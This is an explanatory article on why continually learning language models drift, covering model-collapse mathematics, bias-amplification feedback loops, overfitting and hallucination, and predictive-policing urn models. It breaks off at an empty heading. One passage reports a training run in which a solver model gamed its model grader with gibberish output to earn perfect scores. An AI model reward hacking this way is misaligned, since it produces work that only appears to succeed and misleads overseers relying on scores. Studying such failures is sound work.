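# Why models that keep learning after deployment can drift: bias amplification, overfitting and hallucination

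## How a deployed model can go on learning

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, stops the training, tests the result and releases it. After release, most models learn nothing lasting from the people who use them. Many researchers and companies would like models to keep learning from use, and a few products already do. But a model that keeps learning can also drift, meaning that its behaviour shifts a little with each update and these shifts add up to a change nobody intended.

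In *AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, roughly why a model shouldn't think about what it reads and then train on its own thoughts. People seem to learn from reflecting, daydreaming and sleeping on things, even when no new information comes in. Karpathy agreed that models lack something of the sort. He said that a book gives a person prompts for their own thoughts or for discussion at a book club, and that the knowledge comes from working the material over, whereas a model in training just predicts the book's next word.

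The obvious remedy is to train the model on its own reflections on each chapter, but Karpathy expects this to make the model much worse if it goes on for long. Each reflection looks fine on its own, but ten reflections on the same chapter come out nearly the same. He calls such samples "silently collapsed" because nobody can spot the fault by reading them one at a time. As an example, he says ChatGPT gives only about three different jokes when asked for one.

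These samples lack entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. If $p_i$ is the chance of the $i$-th possible output, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A model that picks evenly among three jokes has an entropy of about 1.6 bits, and one that picks evenly among a thousand has about 10. A single joke from either model might be good, but a million samples from the first contain only three different jokes, and a model trained on them cannot learn the other 997 from them. Model collapse is the degradation of models that train repeatedly on model output, though researchers disagree about which kind of degradation counts.

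Karpathy suspects that commercial priorities are partly to blame. Most of what people want from a model doesn't call for variety, and varied output is harder to evaluate. Developers could force the entropy up, but the model might then start using rare words or a language of its own. At one point he thought there was "possibly no fundamental solution" (he also thinks that people collapse as they age), but a few minutes later he wasn't sure the problem was fundamental. He added that he hadn't run the experiments, so this is an experienced engineer's hunch. The jokes are decent evidence that a chatbot's output lacks variety, but showing that learning from such output does damage requires a retraining experiment.

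### Weights and the usual cycle

Weights are the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them. In one update, the training program feeds the model some text and compares the model's predictions with the words that actually came next. From this it computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the right words a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

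$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the other common kind of training, the model learns from scores instead of imitating a text. The model tries something, a person or program scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

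This procedure does not keep lessons separate. The same weights handle French grammar and Python code, so a training step that improves one can make the other worse. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposes a new way of building models, largely to avoid this problem. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

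Most developers avoid the problem by separating learning from use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. CodeBot's developer trains it on code up to some date, fixes the weights, tests it and releases it. Programmers then use the same version for months, accepting some of its suggestions and rejecting others. The developer may record these choices, but they don't affect CodeBot until the developer trains, tests and releases a second version.

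A model in this state is frozen. Its replies may still vary, because software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, but a given input always produces the same probabilities for every user. Test results therefore continue to apply to the deployed model. However, the model doesn't learn from corrections, so a programmer can correct the same mistake many times and still see it again the next day.

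### Conversation, memory and weights

A system can adapt even if its model is frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of adaptation by where the system stores what it has learned.

In-context learning lasts for one session. If a programmer tells CodeBot that the team indents with tabs, it will use them until the session ends, because the instruction sits in the context window, the text that the model processes before each reply. Storage-based learning lasts longer because the system writes notes or files to an external store and retrieves them in later sessions. CodeBot might save "this team uses tabs" and load that line at the start of each session. In parameter-based learning, experience changes the system's parameters, usually the weights. CodeBot would then tend to use tabs without a saved note,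 possibly for other teams as well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use $z$ for everything inside the system that can affect its reply, including the conversation so far, the notes and the weights. The system draws its reply to a query $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. In a frozen system with no memory, $z$ never changes, so the distribution depends only on the query. Once $z$ can change, two people who ask the same question may get answers from different distributions. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new releases and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user orders), because somebody decides to make those changes. They argue that testers should examine an adaptive system at release and also track how it changes over time.

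The levels also differ in how faithfully they hold information. Patel worked out that Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text. For each token in the context window, the model builds up about 320 kilobytes of working data, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Stored notes are also much easier to remove than lessons in the weights. Somebody can delete a harmful document from the store, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody has a reliable way to cut one bad lesson out of the weights.

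Adaptation within a conversation and through stored memory is already in wide use. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of June 2026, describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and keeps a running summary for later conversations, built for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", for a scheduled process that reviews AI agents' past sessions and reorganises their stored notes. The name is a little misleading, because these products rewrite stored notes without changing the model's weights. Karpathy used "sleep" to mean a process that distils the day's events into the weights of the brain, and he said that language models had no equivalent.

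A system can still improve a good deal this way. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ou works at Epoch AI, an outside research group that doesn't control those models' weights, so the improvement presumably came from text carried from one game to the next.

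Learning in the weights is much rarer. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as still under research, which is roughly right for general-purpose assistants, but at least one product already does it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model whose weights their company, Cursor, updates from users' responses as often as every five hours. On October 27, 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed, with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. As of early December 2026, no leading developer had announced a general assistant whose weights change continuously as people use it. Developers publish little about how often they update their models, so an unannounced one may exist.

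### What a model can learn from

If CodeBot's developer updates the model's weights after release, the risks depend a good deal on where the training signal comes from.

The training data that is easiest to get is CodeBot's own text. Karpathy warned about this case, but researchers are trying it. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a framework in which a model turns a new input into study material and then updates its weights on that material. The input comes from outside, so the model has something new to learn, but any error it makes in writing the study material also goes into its weights.

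CodeBot or a similar model could also score CodeBot's work. Scores help only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which one model solved maths problems and another graded the solutions. The grades suddenly jumped to perfect. People who looked at the solutions found that each began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing in the grader's training resembled this string, and the grader happened to rate it as certainly correct. Earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Karpathy thinks that training against such a judge may work for ten or twenty steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

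User approval adds a judgement from outside the model. Each time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, CodeBot's developer learns something about what that programmer wanted. But people approve of what looks right at the time, and a security hole may not show up for a year. Text that users supply, such as their own code and corrections, contains more information than a click, but it also contains their mistakes, habits and occasionally a deliberate attempt to mislead.

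Fresh data is data from people or the world that the model neither produced nor shaped. For CodeBot, this could be the manual for a new library, written by programmers who have never used CodeBot. Fresh data is the best protection against a model learning only from its own output, but it gets harder to identify as the model becomes popular. When a programmer accepts forty lines from CodeBot, changes two and saves the file, the file looks like human work but is mostly synthetic data, meaning text that a model produced. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview and want agents to learn from their own experience. Experience is only partly fresh, because CodeBot shapes the data by choosing which program to run but doesn't control whether the program crashes.

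A model is in a feedback loop when its outputs affect the data it next trains on, and the loop can be fast or slow. In a fast loop, CodeBot makes suggestions in the morning, programmers respond, and its weights have changed by the evening. The data is then on-policy, meaning that the version being trained also generated it. A bad habit can reinforce itself within days, and the developer has only hours to catch it. In a slow loop, CodeBot's suggestions end up in public code, which its developer gathers a year later to train the second version. The developer has more time to filter the data, and the suggestions are mixed with a great deal of other code. But they are harder to trace by then, and CodeBot's competitors may be training on them too. This slow loop isn't continual learning by Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, but it can still carry a skew from one version to the next, even though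 every version is frozen while people use it.

### Three faults and a moving world

Bias amplification means that a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from, or that the skew grows with each update. Suppose 60 per cent of the programs in CodeBot's training data use one charting library and 40 per cent use another. If CodeBot always suggests the more likely choice, it will suggest the first library every time, even without further training. If the resulting programs go into the next round of training data, the first library's share of that data may rise to 70 or 80 per cent before CodeBot amplifies the skew again.

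A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data or reward that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose that for two weeks most of CodeBot's feedback comes from one bank, where every file must open with a long legal notice. After a few updates, CodeBot starts putting legal notices on a student's homework. The bank's programmers would still call the updates an improvement, because CodeBot now does better on their files.

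A hallucination is a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, CodeBot might tell a programmer to call a function named `sort_by_relevance` and explain what it does, when no such function exists. A frozen CodeBot may repeat this to everyone who asks, but the behavior of a CodeBot that keeps learning depends on the feedback it receives. If the programmer runs the code and the error message reaches the training data, an update can make the false suggestion less likely, but if the programmer clicks "accept" without running the code, the update may make it more likely.

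All three faults occur in frozen models too. Updates add the chance for them to build up after the last thorough test.

A model can also become wrong without changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a CodeBot that finished training in January and has no information about libraries released in March. In December it still answers as it did on release day, even though the world has changed. Engineers often call this "data drift", which can be confusing because the data has changed while the model has not. Stored memory can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that recommends dinner in Singapore to a user who flew home long ago.

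The distinction matters in practice because updating fixes a stale model but can also make a model drift. Sutton and Javed firmly favor updating, arguing that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep revising its approximations. A developer can tell which problem it has by keeping a copy of CodeBot from release day and asking both versions the same questions. If the old copy's answers were right in January and are wrong now, the world has changed. If the two versions disagree about something that hasn't changed since January, such as how to sort a list, the updates are responsible.

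## The mathematics of a model trained on its own output

Users, new data and a changing world can all alter how a deployed model behaves. To isolate the effect of retraining, mathematicians exclude these influences and study a very simple model. They fit a probability distribution to some data, draw a new dataset from the fitted distribution, discard the old data and fit again. They repeat this process many times, and each pass is called a generation.

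Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the best-known analysis of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In what they call early model collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and usually has much less variety.

### Rare events disappear first

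Suppose that 1 per cent of all programs use a certain charting library, and that the first dataset contains 100 programs. The chance that none of them uses the library is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a model that copies the frequencies in its data will give the library a probability of zero. The next 100 programs, which that model generates, can't contain the library, so every later model in the loop will also give it a probability of zero.

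Surviving the first draw doesn't make the library safe. If it turns up exactly once, which also has a probability of about 37 per cent, the model gives it 1 per cent and the same gamble follows. If it turns up three times, its share rises to 3 per cent, and the next draw starts from there. With $N_k$ uses among $n$ samples in generation $k$, the rule is

$$N_{k+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(n, \frac{N_k}{n}\right)$$

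The expected share is the same in every generation, but a share of 0 or 100 per cent is permanent. While at least two libraries remain, there is some chance that all 100 draws come out the same. That chance may be tiny, but it never falls below a fixed positive number, so over enough generations the chain is certain to end with a single library repeated forever. In practice, the libraries usually disappear one at a time.

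The obscure library's expected share stays at 1 per cent throughout, and its final share is either 0 or 100 per cent, so it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Biologists call this process the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe how gene variants disappear from a small population by chance.

How long this takes depends on how common the outcome was at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data is still present after $k$ generations with probability at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. By a sharper version of their formula, a word that occurred once has only about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. Their conclusion that forgetting is slow holds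 for common words, but a fact that appears once in the training data could be gone after a few generations.

### A bell curve that narrows and wanders

Many quantities, such as people's heights, roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers describe it: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Fitting a Gaussian to $n$ samples means computing their mean and variance. To make the variance estimate unbiased (right on average), the sum of squared distances from the sample mean is divided by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

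Shumailov and colleagues proved that repeating this with the same number of samples each time makes the fitted variance fall to zero with probability 1, and makes the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data grow without limit. Their measure of distance, Wasserstein-2, reflects how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

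In one dimension with 100 samples a generation, the whole process fits on one line:

$$\mu_{k+1} \sim N\left(\mu_k, \frac{\sigma_k^2}{100}\right), \qquad \sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{99}}{99}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the fitted mean and variance, and $\chi^2_{99}$ is a random number that averages 99. Each generation therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance never changes.

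In a typical run, the variance shrinks. The random factor is usually about 14 per cent above or below 1, and a 14 per cent rise followed by a 14 per cent fall leaves $1.14 \times 0.86$, or about 98 per cent, of the original variance. A typical run therefore loses about 1 per cent of its variance per generation and has about 36 per cent left after 100 generations. The expected value stays at 100 per cent because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs, which pulls up the average.

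Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated a close variant of this loop 10,000 times, with 100 samples per generation and a known mean. After 100 generations, about 10 per cent of the runs had lost at least 95 per cent of their variance. After 500 generations, more than 70 per cent had. By then, however, the largest variance in any run was over 10,000 times the original, and the average squared error was above 12,000. One run with a variance of about 11,000 would be enough to produce that average, so a developer who trains one model can learn almost nothing from the average about what to expect. For this reason, Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should define collapse by its probability in a single run.

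The mean also shifts each generation, by a random step whose expected square is one hundredth of the original variance. The size of a step depends on how wide the curve is by then, but each step is as likely to go up as down, so the expected squares add. After 100 generations they add up to the original variance, so the root-mean-square shift in the mean is about one original standard deviation. A model that began with heights averaging 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10 might by then have a mean of about 178 and a standard deviation of 6.

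The narrowing reduces the model's variety, even if what remains is accurate. The wandering makes the model wrong about the most ordinary case, and because the curve has also narrowed, the model gives the true one a lower probability than before. A test that measures only variety would miss the wandering, and pooling many runs would hide the narrowing. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) shows that the variance of a sample from generation $k$ across all possible runs is $\sigma^2(1 + k/n)$. After 100 generations that is twice the original variance, although most of the individual curves have become narrower.

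Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this distinction to criticise how people read the theorem. In one dimension the squared distance is

$$(\mu_k - \mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_k - \sigma_0)^2$$

and only the first part has an expected value that grows without limit. The distance therefore diverges because the centre wanders, and the loss of rare cases has nothing to do with it. They write that the second part goes to zero, which is a slip, since a curve with no width still differs from the original. But that part does stay bounded, so their conclusion holds.

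Ott (2025) notes in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, that the steps of the mean shrink along with the variance, so in almost every run the mean eventually stops moving. The distribution then ends as a spike at a finite distance from the true mean. The expected distance still diverges because of rare runs in which the distribution becomes very wide.

### Three sources of error

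So far the model could represent the data perfectly and the fitting was exact, so all the damage came from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the main cause. The error disappears as the number of samples approaches infinity, and for a Gaussian the damage builds up slowly when each generation has many samples. With a million samples per generation, a typical run would need about a million generations to lose as much variance as the run above lost in 100. If finite samples were the only source of error, a developer with trillions of words of training text could mostly ignore the narrowing, but not the loss of things that appear only once or twice.

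The second source is limited expressiveness, which means the model cannot represent the true distribution however much data it has. If someone fits a single bell curve to the heights of toddlers and adults together, the curve will peak at a height that few of either have. By itself, this source introduces error only once, because the next model fits a bell curve to the first model's output, which already follows a bell curve. But that output still contains the original error.

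The third source of error is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a large enough network, a learning procedure may favour some solutions over others, or minimise a loss that doesn't quite measure what the developer wants. The resulting error can recur in the same direction at every generation. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the variance stays fixed and the fitting procedure adds a small constant push to the mean. With 100 samples, the push is a tenth of a standard deviation, the same size as the random step. After 100 generations, the random steps have mostly cancelled and moved the mean about one standard deviation, while the pushes have added up to ten standard deviations.

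It is hard to predict the behaviour of a large neural network from the Gaussian case. Shumailov and colleagues say that a more expressive model may correct for sampling noise or compound it. Suresh and colleagues' reassuring rates assume a near-optimal fitting procedure, and nobody has proved that large language model training is near-optimal.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

All of these results assume that each new dataset replaces the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the developer adds new data to the old. They used linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from $d$ input numbers by giving each input a weight. The real data follow $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ is the true set of weights and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $T$ real examples.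 It then produces $T$ new answers, with fresh noise of the same variance, for the next model to learn from.

If each dataset replaces the last, every model inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent one. The expected error of the $n$th model, a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

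If the datasets accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. It moves the weights by $1/i$ as much, and it adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, and the larger size alone might explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore describe a halfway case, in which the developer discards the old data but makes the $i$th synthetic dataset $i$ times as large as the first. The $i$th round then adds an error of $1/i$, so the total grows logarithmically. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

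| Models trained so far | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Synthetic datasets that grow faster can also keep the error bounded. Xu and colleagues show that, for an unbiased estimate of a mean, the dataset must grow slightly faster than linearly with the number of rounds $t$, for example as $t^{1.1}$. With the constant push described above, it must grow faster than $t^2$. Doubling the dataset each round keeps the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate below twice the first model's, but after twenty doublings the dataset is about a million times its original size.

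Ott finds a similar condition for the Gaussian, whose variance avoids collapse only if the sum of $1/M_i$ is finite, where $M_i$ is the number of samples in round $i$. Ott tests this with sample sizes that grow as $i \log i$ and reports no collapse in 2,000 rounds. That schedule fails the condition because its sum is infinite, but the sum grows so slowly that 2,000 rounds wouldn't reveal the collapse.

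Accumulation also works for the Gaussian. Ott reports that the variance settles above zero, and Ott's formula implies that with batches of 100 the expected variance levels off at about 98 per cent of the original. Xu and colleagues note that Dey and Donoho extended the regression result to a wide family of standard distributions.

A bounded error can still be much larger than the error from training on fresh data. With $d = 10$ and $T = 111$, the developer has 11,100 examples after 100 rounds of accumulation, and the model's error is about 1.6 times that of the first model. If all 11,100 examples had been fresh, the error would be about 180 times smaller than it is with accumulation. In this setting, accumulating synthetic data keeps the error bounded but doesn't add information the model can learn from.

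A model that learns online fits neither case exactly. It may discard each batch after use, as in replacement, but it takes a small step from its old weights instead of fitting from scratch. Suppose each update moves the Gaussian's mean only a tenth of the way towards the mean of the new samples, with the variance held fixed. Each random step is then ten times smaller, so the mean needs about 10,000 updates instead of 100 to drift one standard deviation. Small steps slow the drift but don't pull the mean back towards its original value. Storing the original data does pull it back, because every later fit includes that data.

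### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether accumulation avoids model collapse depends on how "model collapse" is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. The definition was often unstated, and some papers used more than one. In the list below, "error" means the expected error on real data.

1. The error rises catastrophically (papers often don't say how much that is).
2. The error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
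3. The error grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variety of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. Extra data helps less than the usual trend for real data predicts.
6. Whole groups in the real data vanish or blur into one another.
7. Rare cases vanish.
8. The model starts to produce things that the real data would never contain.

The error in the table's accumulation column rises by about 64 per cent and then levels off, which counts as model collapse under the second definition but not the third.

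Two groups of researchers have disagreed in this way. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image model on a mixture of real faces and its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer co-wrote the second paper and so isn't neutral, but the diagnosis is right, because neither group had misread the graph.

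Whether the Gaussian theorem shows collapse also depends on the definition. Shumailov and colleagues present the growing expected distance as a sign of collapse. Ott points out that the distance settles down in almost every run, and concludes that the model collapses in the sense of vanishing variance but not in the sense of diverging error. In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues use the term in an eighth sense.

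### How much fresh data is enough

Keeping the original data forever protects a model against drift, but relying on old data also leaves the model out of date. A model that keeps learning needs fresh data anyway to stay current, and even a small amount changes the mathematics substantially.

Return to the Gaussian with 100 samples a generation, and let a share $f$ of them come from the real world each time. Before any new noise arrives, each fit shrinks the mean's existing error by a factor of $1-f$. If the variance stays near its original value, the pull and the noise balance when the typical error is

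$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(1-f)^2}}$$

With 10 per cent fresh data this is about 0.23 standard deviations, and with 1 per cent it is about 0.7. Fresh data can also bring back rare events. If each generation includes ten fresh programs, a library that 1 per cent of programmers use but that has vanished from the data has almost a 10 per cent chance of reappearing in each generation.

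That calculation assumes that the model samples faithfully from what it has learned. Developers often set the sampling "temperature" below 1, which favours likely outputs. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, include temperature in a model of a dataset that grows with both human and synthetic items. If $r$ is the number of human items added for each synthetic one, the learned probabilities $\theta$ follow in the long run

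$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \tau(\theta) - \theta + r(\theta_0 - \theta) + \text{training error}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the human distribution and $\tau(\theta)$ is what the model produces after the temperature adjustment.

In the earlier example, people use two charting libraries 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of one half squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. If there is no training error, the first library's share rises to 100 per cent without human data. With one human item for each synthetic one, it settles at 75 per cent, and with nine, at about 61 per cent. Fresh human data stops the runaway in both mixed cases, but an even mixture leaves a large and permanent bias amplification, which a developer would miss by checking only whether the model had stopped changing.

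Marchi and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the loop settles close to its equilibrium. They argue that earlier guarantees were too optimistic because they used the straight-line distance between probability distributions. If one distribution spreads its probability evenly over half of a million outcomes and another over the other half, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.002, even though they share no outcomes. With a measure that reflects this difference, the required ratio is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the rarest outcome's probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, the temperature is 1 and there is no training error, the formula gives about 20,000 human items for every synthetic one.

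The theorem gives an amount of human data that is enough, but doesn't show that less would fail. At a temperature of 1, $\tau(\theta)$ equals $\theta$, so the first two terms cancel, and without training error any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model back to the human distribution.

Other recent work gives no universal threshold either. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. With 10 per cent fresh data per round, errors accumulated and the distribution spread out, while with 90 per cent it stayed stable. This spreading is the opposite of the narrowing in the Gaussian case, so a developer who watched only for lost variety would have missed it.

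*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes theoretical results that seem to conflict. Some proofs show that a large enough share of real data keeps the loop stable, while Dohmatob and colleagues prove that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to Ott, this collapse can occur with as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data. Much of the conflict again comes from different definitions of collapse. For Dohmatob and colleagues, a model collapses when more data no longer improves it as it should, which can happen without the model getting worse.

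These results mostly describe what happens after very many rounds. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from a single generation to estimate the probability that a rare group will disappear within a given number of rounds. In its setup, each model trains on a fixed quota of fresh data and a fixed quota of its immediate predecessor's output. Such an estimate is more useful than a limit at infinity to a developer who plans fifty updates before the next full retraining.

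## The mathematics of loops that run through users

With enough samples, the random loss of rare cases becomes negligible. A bias can still grow, because a deployed model affects the data its developer later collects. If a model tags photographs, its tags end up in the next dataset. If it directs police patrols, the police mostly record crime where it sent them.

### Always giving the likeliest answer

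Suppose a model tags photographs of women in hospital uniform, of whom 60 per cent are nurses and 40 per cent are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. If the model always gives the likelier tag, it tags every woman as a nurse, and a dataset of its tags has a 100/0 split. If it picks tags at random according to their probabilities, the split stays at 60/40. More data wouldn't correct the 100/0 split, because the first model would produce it even if its probabilities were exactly right.

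Always answering "nurse" is also more accurate than picking at random, because it is right for 60 per cent of the photographs rather than 52 per cent ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A developer who chooses between the two rules by accuracy will therefore choose the one that amplifies the bias.

The example comes, with slightly different numbers, from Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*. In their setup, the dataset grows each round by $m$ examples that people labelled and $k$ that the current model labelled, and the developer retrains on everything. They call the gap between the bias of a model's output and the bias of its training data the calibration error. If it never exceeds $\delta$, the model's bias never moves further from the human starting point than

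$$\frac{m+k}{m} \times \delta$$

To see why, suppose the dataset's bias has settled at $b$ above the human level. The model adds at most $\delta$, so its labels have a bias of up to $b + \delta$, while new human labels have none. At that maximum, the dataset's bias stays at $b$ only if $b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$, which gives $b = k\delta/m$. Adding the model's own $\delta$ gives the formula. If people supply a fifth of the new labels, an error of one percentage point can grow to at most five, but if they supply none, the formula gives no limit.

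Taori and Hashimoto tested this on an image dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier always chose the label it rated most likely, but networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions of labels in that data anyway. One can picture such a network as giving each new image the label of a similar training image, and those labels occur in the original proportions.

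A second test used pictures of activities such as cooking. In categories where about 70 per cent of the people were women, the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time, so $\delta$ was 20 points and the formula allowed the bias to reach its maximum. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when 80 per cent of the labels came from the model, and 95 per cent when half did. In categories where most people were men, the predictions shifted further towards "male". Human labels helped little because the initial calibration error was so large.

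The third test used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely whole text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeded the predicted limit, which is possible because the researchers estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone. They then deliberately overfitted GPT-2 by making five times as many passes through the data, so that it would reproduce the data's proportions. The final count fell to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

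People can also feed a model's answers back into its training without labelling anything. *LLM Biases* (2026) considers users who let an AI agent choose for them, so the logs mix their own choices with the agent's. Its proposition is that retraining on this mixture makes the choices more concentrated.

### Recording only what the model looks for

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. It represents the records as an urn with one ball per recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in, but crimes in the other area add no ball because no officer is there to record them.

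If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of patrols settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10 and 11 per cent, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols.

Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and a 20 per cent chance in B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. An average run goes as follows.

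| Day | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 600 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

B has two thirds of the crime, so by the researchers' standard it should get 67 per cent of the patrols. The urn reaches that share on about day 250 and then exceeds it, because B now gets more patrols as well as having more crime per patrol.

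The theorem gives only the final result, which can take a very long time to reach. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the same calculation puts B at 90 per cent after about nine billion years, so early luck would matter far more over any realistic period. The loop runs faster if old records expire. In a simulation using data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, though estimates of drug use implied that the first should get only 61 per cent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards giving the first area all the patrols.

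They correct this by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and recording the crime only if the two colours differ. If B gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the police record 10 per cent of the crimes they find there and 90 per cent of those they find in A. The chance of recording a crime is $0.9 \times 0.1$ times the crime rate in B, and $0.1 \times 0.9$ times the crime rate in A, so the effect of patrolling cancels out. In simulations, the urn then settled near the true shares. The same filter worked on the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions stayed noisy.

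Residents' crime reports don't depend on where police patrol, so they limit the runaway feedback. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example above, B's share settles at about 73 per cent, which is still too high but far below 100. This result and the correction both assume that residents report crime, and police find it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence against this assumption.

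*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems on simulations of Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios unless the pattern of crime changed and drew police to other neighbourhoods. The systems responded differently to feedback, so a result for one urn model may not apply to a particular product.

CodeBot has the same limitation, because programmers can accept or reject only what it suggests. If it suggests the second charting library one time in ten, its developer can give more weight to programmers' responses to those suggestions, but if it never suggests that library, there are no responses to weight.

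### Keeping what people like

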